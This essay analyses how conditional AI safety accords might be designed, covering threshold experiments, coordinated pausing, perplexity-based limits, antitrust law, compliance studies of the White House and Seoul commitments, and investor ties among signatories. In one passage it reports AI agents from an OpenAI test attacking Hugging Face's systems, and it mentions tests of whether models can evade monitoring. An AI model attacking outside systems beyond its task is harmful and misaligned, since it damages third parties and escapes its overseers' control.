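Experiments suggest that people cooperate more readily when each of them is needed. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, gave $5 to each member of groups of seven. If enough members gave up their money (three in some groups, five in others), all seven received $10. Groups that could talk beforehand named exactly as many contributors as they needed, so each person named could see that keeping the $5 would mean losing the $10. These groups obtained the bonus.

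As the previous section mentioned, cooperation broke down in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* when players did not know where disaster began. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's design shows why. Each of the ten players had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. In a group with exactly 150, a player who took back a €1 chip would save €1 and lose €15.05, so nobody had a reason to.

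In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, so the group was certain to be safe only if it contributed 200. If a player then took back one expensive chip, the chance of disaster rose by only one percentage point. The player would save €1 and lose an average of 15 cents from the added risk, plus the 5 cents that the chip would have paid. Players therefore have a reason to contribute enough chips to guarantee safety only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges of different widths in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found that behaviour differed markedly on either side of a dividing line of this kind.

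The drafters of an accord choose how many signatories it needs to take effect, so AI developers can know that threshold exactly even though nobody can tell them where disaster begins. Suppose, as in the earlier example where only four would join, that each of eight equal developers loses 10 by restraining itself and gives a benefit of 3 to every developer, including itself. If the accord takes effect only when all eight sign, each developer gets 14 by signing with the others and nothing by refusing, so all of them sign.

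However, the eighth developer may doubt that the other seven would keep to the condition. If the seven have signed and the eighth refuses, the seven could each gain 11 by going ahead without it, and the eighth would then receive 21 without restraining anything. An entry condition of eight holds only if the seven cannot easily amend it, or if they would rather have no accord than one with a free rider.

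Many people seem to have that preference. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put players in groups of four, where each token a player contributed returned 0.4 or 0.65 tokens to everyone in the group. Players could join an organisation that would make its members contribute everything, but it took effect only if all who had joined then voted for it. With the lower return, an organisation of three was enough to make each member better off, but players often voted down organisations that left somebody outside to benefit for free. A high threshold may therefore be more credible than the payoffs alone would imply, though it would also lead to more failures. The players had small sums at stake and decided for themselves, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with companies that answer to investors.

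### Promises that depend on other promises

An assurance contract is a private agreement in which each party promises to contribute if enough others promise too, and otherwise owes nothing. Crowdfunding sites work this way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Such a contract lets a company sign early without having to restrain itself alone.

Having an accord take effect only once enough companies join does not remove the temptation to let others do the work. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tested two rules in games where people could give up $5 to help earn everyone in their group a $10 bonus. One rule refunded contributors if too few others contributed, which removed the fear of wasting the money. The other required everyone to contribute once enough people had done so, which removed the gain from staying out. The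 refund did little to raise contributions, while the second rule raised them considerably. An accord can easily copy the refund, but only a government can compel the companies that stay out.

Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, proposed that the organiser pay everyone who signed if the contract fails. Suppose the contract needs all eight developers, and each signatory would receive 1 if it fails. A developer then does better by signing, regardless of what it expects the others to do, since it gets 14 rather than 0 if all the others sign and 1 rather than 0 if any of them doesn't. But whoever offers the payment becomes a sponsor, and a shell company could sign just to collect it.

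Companies might also set different conditions. Suppose that the 35% developer refuses to sign, and the other four have 65% between them. The 20% developer has promised to slow down only if signatories cover 90% of frontier training, and the 12% developer only if they cover 70%. Neither promise takes effect, so coverage falls to 33%. The 25% and 8% developers require 60% and 50% coverage, so their promises lapse as well. One refusal has stopped four willing developers from slowing down. If none of the four had required more than 60% coverage, all four promises would have taken effect.

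A developer can also use a conditional promise as an excuse not to act. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The company wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms, but it did not name them. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse. The objection is right about any condition that requires every developer to take part. It would have less force against a pledge that named four rivals or specified a share of computing power, because outsiders could then see how close the condition was to being met and who was holding it up.

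### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed design for a conditional AI accord is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes its five steps. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, and stops developing and deploying similar models. Other developers are told of the failure and stop work on similar models too. Nobody publishes related research in the meantime. The developers then study the capability, add precautions, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

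An accord on pausing needs both an entry condition, which determines when it starts to bind its members, and a test whose failure requires those members to pause. Alaga and Schuett concentrate on the second. They describe four versions of their scheme, which differ in what commits a developer to pause.

In the first version, developers promise nothing and pause under public pressure, so there is no membership or entry condition. In the second, developers sign a contract with one another to commission third-party tests, notify each other of failures and pause when any of them fails. In the third, each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells the others when one developer's model fails. This version could start with two developers and add more one contract at a time, and each contract could include its own entry condition. In the fourth, a law requires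 the pauses, so it applies to every developer in the country whether or not it would have signed. The scheme is meant for frontier developers generally, and no version lists companies that must join.

Dependence matters more here than in the parallel promises of the White House Accord, because one member's failed test stops the others' work. A sponsor that was ahead might want a pause that stopped its rivals' work on similar models. If it controlled a smaller signatory, it could have that company submit a model that was bound to fail. This tactic would have significant drawbacks, since the company would need a model with a dangerous capability and the sponsor would have to pause too. Still, the members should know which of them have the same owner before one company's result can stop everyone.

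### The calls for a slower pace

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier AI capability, backed by a new international organisation. The idea of a joint limit came under serious discussion in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from an OpenAI test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included researchers at OpenAI. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not bind any company.

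On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever others did. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the first step needs no partners. The second defines its members by the kind of country they are in, but Amodei does not list the companies or say how many would be enough to begin.

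Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" soon afterwards, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. These leaders endorsed a direction, and Hassabis said the details still needed work. Altman promised to admit evaluators as well, but no leader said which companies' agreement would be enough for their own company to accept a limit.

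Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose a shared slowdown, as noted in the first section, and the accord they promoted later that month fits this position. It does not name anyone who must join. Because its signatories make parallel promises, holdouts are not a problem for them, but no company gains a reason to accept a burden it would not have accepted alone. Their opposition also matters for a stronger accord. If such an accord could take effect only once every frontier developer had joined, Zuckerberg could block it by keeping Meta out. If it could take effect without Meta, Meta could gain ground while the others slowed down. Nvidia would not need to be on a list of developers, though it supplies chips to many of them.

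Chinese developers pose the same choice on a larger scale. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at about six or seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would give them less to learn from. If that is right, an accord could take effect without Chinese signatories and still last for a while. Requiring them to sign first could keep the accord from taking effect, as similar requirements did with the test-ban treaty.

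### A shared limit on capability

In November, OpenAI proposed limits tied to models rather than dates. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

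Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for such limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to rise as safety techniques improve, and they want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They argue that a company more cautious than its rivals loses ground unless they all share a standard, and they cite OpenAI's own pause in September. They write that the underlying commitment is one "every frontier lab should be willing to make". But neither text names those labs, specifies how many would have to agree, or sets the first limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI has not proposed anyone to check compliance or any penalty for a breach.

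A numerical limit would give developers something visible to agree on, but not the certainty that Barrett and Dannenberg's players had. Those players stopped at 150 chips because anything less would have brought disaster. Nothing in particular happens when a model falls below 0.70, so a developer would stay above that figure only if the others would respond when it didn't.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found perplexity too weak to serve as a limit by itself. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, not the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same perplexity figure, 0.904 and 0.902,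 but score 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, with outside auditors inside the companies and a delay before they use a new model to build its successor.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reached a similar conclusion two days before Kaplan in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They consider a limit on perplexity worthwhile but weaker than other ways of slowing development, and they note that a company could deliberately train a very capable model to score badly. For an accord, this means a company might remain a member in good standing while gaining on the others.

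Under the plan Kaplan describes, each company would adopt the common limits individually. On that reading, the plan has no entry condition and any company can begin at once. As far as the published accounts show, Kaplan's reply does not name who must join. Pachocki also wrote of an industry standard to which developers are committed, which sounds more like an agreement. Whether companies adopt the same limit separately or agree to it together also matters to their lawyers.

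### When rivals agree to produce less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without hearing the justification. Agreements to limit output are normally illegal per se. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

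The offence is the agreement itself, so the legal risk depends on how the accord is designed. A company that pauses by itself has agreed to nothing and is fairly safe, according to Felstead. A contract to pause together carries a considerable risk of being held illegal per se. Separate contracts with one auditor are easier to defend, particularly if the tests leave no room for discretion, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output. A pause that a law requires is not a conspiracy.

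This is a problem for every accord whose promises depend on one another. Felstead observes that the commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement exists. An entry condition would be further proof, since it records that each company restrained itself because the others did. American law thus favours parallel promises, which are the least able to hold companies to anything costly. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do may carry some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its competitor to collude, although it did not allege that the competitor had accepted.

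Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous structures, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the industry. But a company that relied on this could be sued by state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

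Existing legal protection is only partial, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also concludes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for participants who notify the government. Companies could probably use it for joint safety testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, modeled on a 2015 cybersecurity law, would instead exempt the exchange of information and assistance about frontier risks.

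The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress. A company can ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a planned arrangement. The two agencies could also replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into doing so in 2026. But the old guidelines would have helped little, because their safe zone covered only collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, or research projects that left at least three other independently controlled efforts in competition. An accord that covered enough of the frontier to reduce the risk would fail both tests. New guidance also would not bind private plaintiffs.

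Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support, which Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes as a request for an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect established companies from newcomers. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules for everyone. These critics have a point about membership, because the companies an accord most needs would also profit most from a cartel, and a waiver could let them exclude rivals as well as slow down. A narrow waiver would therefore have to specify what the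 companies may discuss, and an open membership rule would make it harder to abuse.

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. He is right about audits and precautions within a company, but a joint limit on development carries the most legal risk. Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest remedy, though an unlikely one in the near term. On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law and wrote that only a law could ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a law would bind Meta and Anthropic on the same day, so American companies would not need to negotiate an entry condition, though an agreement with other countries would still need one.

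## Do accords with more signatories keep their promises better?

Nobody has measured whether having more signatories makes an AI accord work better or worse. Researchers have checked compliance in detail for only two company accords, the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, which grew to similar numbers of signatories, 16 and 20. The accord of September 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles are too new to score. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the first to sign the Principles.

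Existing studies compare companies within one accord. Early signatories, late signatories and companies that never signed differ in many ways besides the number of signatories on the list they joined, so these comparisons need care. The chemical industry and banks have longer records, which help answer some questions that the AI studies leave open.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed these commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company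 on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the other scores with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

| Signed | Companies | Indicators met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 145 of 210 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 107 of 240 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 4 of 30 | 13% |
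| All | 16 | 256 of 480 | 53% |

The average score for the whole list fell from 69% to 56% when the September group joined, and to 53% with Apple, because the newcomers scored lower than the first seven. The drop is not evidence that the first seven kept their promises less well after others joined. The newcomers also account for 111 of the 256 indicators met, so the results can support either a short list, judged by the average, or a long one, judged by the total.

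Time since signing explains little of the gap between the two large groups, because both signed more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments. The gap is even wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for safety practices, and other companies. The Forum's six members average 74%, and the other ten companies average 41%. But all six members signed in July 2023, and Inflection is the only early signatory outside the Forum, so it is the only company that could help separate the effect of early signing from that of membership. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average, but it is a poor test because Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024.

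The companies also do different kinds of work. Several in the September group train few models of their own and mainly build products on other developers' models, so a promise to protect model weights means little to them. The terms changed too, from covering only models more powerful than any then on the market in the July text to covering any model more powerful than the company's own best in the September text. The later signatories scored lower even though their promise would apply to their ordinary new models.

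These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it publicly, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 23% in another, entirely because Palantir gets zero in one count and full marks in the other. Some high scores are equally doubtful. Fourteen companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either.

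Even an accurate score would not measure the effect of signing. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but customers would expect that even without the accord. Suppose that signing raised every company's score by ten points. A careful company might go from 60% to 70%, and a less careful one that signed later from 35% to 45%. Signing would have helped both equally, and the 25-point gap between them would have existed before either signed. To separate the effect of signing from differences in which companies sign, a study would need scores from before and after signing, for both signatories and non-signatories. Wang and colleagues have only scores from after signing, and only for signatories.

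### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul signatories made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model becomes too dangerous. By the summit, the number of signatories had grown from 16 companies to 20. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

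METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

That is still the latest full count and the last to measure the pledge alone, because since 1 January 2026 a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, June 2026) gave the same total and noted that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

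Late signing made little difference. Ten of the original 16 signatories published a framework, as did two of the four that joined later, but with so few latecomers, a single company could have changed this result. The difference was again clearer between members of the Frontier Model Forum and other signatories. All six members published, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. Forum members are mostly large, rich and close to the frontier, and any of these traits could explain why they comply more often.

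The twelve published frameworks vary widely in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers deliberately set a high standard, which no young industry could be expected to meet in full. Still, a company that combined the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would score 54%.

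Many of the low marks come from wording that leaves the company free to decide later, such as "may consider" pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues scored the texts at face value, so a well-written framework that nobody follows would still score well. They mention that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual model report. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The Midas Project, a watchdog, was more generous but gave no company better than a B−, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

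The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

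The index allows a small comparison between signatories and non-signatories. Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul but had still not published a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. On a scale where an A is worth 4, the two signatories scored 0.88 and 0.33, and the two non-signatories 0.87 and 0.47. For these four companies, knowing who signed at Seoul reveals almost nothing about conduct. However, Alibaba and DeepSeek had made other promises, as two of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese set of safety commitments in December 2024. Five more companies signed an updated version the next year. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

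Signatories have done worst at keeping the most demanding Seoul promise, to hold back a model that remains too dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026, citing the difficulty of acting without others. These four companies have the highest grades in the index. They kept the promise to publish a framework, which required little sacrifice, and then rewrote the part that might have made them lose a lead. Having twenty signatories did not prevent this, because no company's promise to stop depended on another's.

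### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Members accept codes of conduct on pollution, production safety and other matters. Jennifer Nash, a policy researcher, observes that trade associations adopt such codes mainly in industries the public distrusts. Companies outside the association share many of the benefits, including a better public image for the industry, without having to follow the codes.

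King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They followed about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but more slowly at member companies. Lenox attributed the general improvement to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

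Members tended to be larger, and dirtier for their size, than companies that stayed out, so their slow progress might reflect who joined rather than the effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but do not otherwise affect its pollution. Differences in membership that come from these factors work somewhat like random assignment. They estimated that joining raised pollution from members' plants, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

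The same two economists found the opposite for accidents, which membership reduced. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used regulatory pressure over pollution as its instrument, since that pressure could push a company to join without making its plants safer. The results may differ because an explosion is public and expensive for the company that suffers it, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so, an AI accord might do more to prevent embarrassing failures than to reduce risks that a developer can pass on to others.

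Economists have not settled whether voluntary programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some studies find them quite effective against pollution and others find them useless or harmful. The studies of Responsible Care described above cover the years before it had real checks. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, from 2005 it required every member to obtain independent certification. King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on an impartial judgement of who complies.

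None of these studies varied the number of members, so they cannot show that a smaller Responsible Care would have worked better. They do show how membership can attract companies that need the program's good reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection and distinguishes it from moral hazard, where a company makes less effort after joining. An accord can reduce adverse selection by checking applicants before it admits them, but reducing moral hazard requires checking members for as long as they belong.

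### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The finance arm of the United Nations Environment Programme launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks. Each promised to bring the emissions from its lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. Within three years the alliance had more than 140 members, who together held about 40% of the world's banking assets.

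The largest American members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance left within five weeks. Goldman Sachs left first, on 6 December 2024, and Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by 7 January 2025. Republican officials had accused members of colluding against oil and gas companies, and Donald Trump was about to return to office. The largest Canadian banks left soon afterwards, followed by several Japanese ones. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to drop the requirement that their targets be consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C, but HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. The alliance suspended its work that month and closed in October after a member vote, with more than 100 banks still listed as members.

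Growth in membership may not have changed lending much either. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, in *Business as Usual* (2024), studied banks' voluntary climate commitments using lending records from 19 European countries. The banks most exposed to polluting industries were especially likely to make such commitments, much as dirtier companies had joined Responsible Care. Banks that made commitments did not then cut their lending to those industries any more than other banks did.

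The American banks left the alliance under political pressure that a group of ten would have felt just as much, and perhaps more, since each bank would have been more conspicuous. The alliance's size was therefore not to blame for its collapse. But the 100 or so banks that remained could not make up for the few that had left. When the alliance closed, it still had more than twice as many members as at its launch, so anyone who judged it by the count would have seen little wrong.

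### Broad or strict?

The best argument for a broad accord is that it changes what people expect of every company, including non-signatories. METR's first survey of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. Sixteen months later there were twelve, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York had put similar requirements into binding rules or supporting codes. Some of those frameworks would probably have appeared without the Seoul summit, but it is hard to believe that Naver, G42 and Cohere would all have written one so soon. A long list of signatories also makes failure to comply more visible, because METR could not name six companies as having broken their promise if they had never made one.

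Members of a broad accord can also learn from each other, and the weakest have the most room to improve. Anthropic's framework scored 34%, while all twelve frameworks together could reach 54%, which shows that the best ideas are scattered among them. Meta and xAI scored highest on working out how a model might cause a catastrophe, though xAI's framework scored only 16% overall. A small accord limited to the top overall scorers would not have had xAI's ideas to copy.

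Supporters of strict accords reply that a signature is worth something only if a careless company would hesitate to give it. When joining costs little and nobody checks, companies with poor records have the most to gain from being on the list, as was the case with Responsible Care. Customers and regulators then learn less from a careful company's membership. A small group can agree on precise obligations, notice when a member breaks them and threaten to expel it. Members can also trust one another with information they would not give to twenty companies. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reported in February 2026 that they had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what.

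Broad accords have the better record for promises that demand little, such as publishing a framework, but they have no good record for demanding ones. The four leading companies weakened their pause pledges while remaining on the Seoul list, and the banking alliance lost its largest members as its promises became politically harder to keep. Nobody has tried a strict AI accord that required real restraint, so these cases are not yet evidence that one would do better. The theory of self-enforcing agreements suggests that it would attract few members, and the developers that stayed out might be the ones that matter most.

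The choice may be less stark than this debate implies. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to what each company does. A single accord could ask every signatory to publish its safety practices and ask only frontier developers to accept limits and outside checks. The limits and checks would need a separate list of signatories with its own entry condition. Otherwise, companies that had agreed only to publish their practices would make support for the limits and checks look wider than it was.

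### Similar conduct and separate decisions

Compliance scores record what each company did, but not who decided it. A subsidiary that published its parent's framework under its own name could earn the same marks as a company that developed its own. Neither the White House scores nor the framework scores account for ownership, funding or supply ties between companies.

Companies can also earn the same mark for the same reason. All 16 White House signatories received a point for joining a forum on safety standards because all 16 belonged to one government body, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical guidance on carrying out safety commitments, and its members may resemble each other partly because they have read the same guidance. As with signatures, shared reasons make these marks weaker evidence that the companies decided independently, even where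 no company controls another.

The Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial, governance or commercial ties to them. Asking the same question about ties between signatories would supply part of what the compliance studies lack. It would help in interpreting the retreat from the pause pledges, for example, because the scores would look the same whether the four companies watched their rivals and reached the same conclusion separately or all followed one leader. The six American banks that left their alliance within five weeks faced a common political threat, and nothing suggests that any of them took orders from another, but the timing of their exits alone could not have ruled that out.

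## When does one signatory depend on another?

A list of signatories does not show who made each signatory's decisions either. In the 2024 AI Elections Accord, technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI-generated content in elections. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 names, including Microsoft, GitHub and LinkedIn. Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016 and GitHub in 2018, so the three are affiliates, meaning organisations under common control. Counting them as one leaves 25 signatories, provided no others share a parent.

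Several of the 25 had looser ties when they signed. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and Inflection, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. Microsoft's venture fund had led an investment in Truepic, which authenticates photographs, and Adobe had also invested. Two signatories can also be tied through a company that didn't sign. The Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm, the chip designer, and has since become one of OpenAI's largest investors.

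Removing OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Truepic from the count would go too far, since nobody has shown that any of them signed on an investor's orders. Under the first section's invented numbers, if each of the four copied an investor one time in ten and otherwise judged for itself, its signature would carry about 83% of the information in an independent one, and the effective number of signatories would be 24.3. If each copied half the time, the effective number would be 22.5. Nobody has measured how often companies copy their investors, but outsiders can often find out which ties exist and work out how a sponsor could use them.

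### How a tie becomes pressure

A threat works if the threatened company would lose more by refusing than by complying, and believes the other company would follow through. Suppose a cloud company wants a developer to vote against a new safety standard and threatens to cut off its servers. Voting that way would cost the developer $500 million in lost customers, but losing the servers would delay its next model and cost it $2 billion. The developer might still refuse if it doubts the threat, because the cloud company would lose $1 billion in rent by cutting it off. When computing power is scarce, however, the cloud company can rent the same servers to somebody else within days, so it would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat.

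A shareholder with most of the votes can usually replace the board, so it has control without needing to make threats. A smaller shareholder can oppose management at meetings, sell its shares or refuse to invest again. Refusing to invest is a serious threat to a developer that spends more than it earns.

A board seat gives its holder one vote among several and early knowledge of the company's plans. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments a month later, as did the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's government. There is no public evidence that anyone told G42 to sign, but it had ties to two of the other 15 original signatories, to Microsoft through its board and to the institute through its home government. Even a tiny shareholding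 can come with a seat. A Chinese state fund acquired 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, along with the right to appoint a director.

An investor can also negotiate a veto over particular decisions, such as the annual budget or an issue of new shares. Even if those decisions have nothing to do with safety, the investor can withhold consent until the company changes its position on an accord.

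In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found terms that gave the investors rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to limit the developers' dealings with others, and terms that required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. They were concerned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. Both effects would matter in an accord, because an investor can more easily threaten a developer that can't move its models elsewhere, and can tell which threat would hurt most if it knows the developer's plans.

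Lenders have similar power over a company that can't repay or refinance its debt. A company that sells mainly through another company's platform could lose its customers if the platform dropped its products.

Licences matter most to companies that build on someone else's model. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude, at a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. This shows how quickly a supplier can withdraw access, although the dispute was between competitors and had nothing to do with an accord.

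A grant puts pressure on a recipient that needs it renewed, which is a particular problem for nonprofit signatories. Some grants also give the funder formal power. When Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

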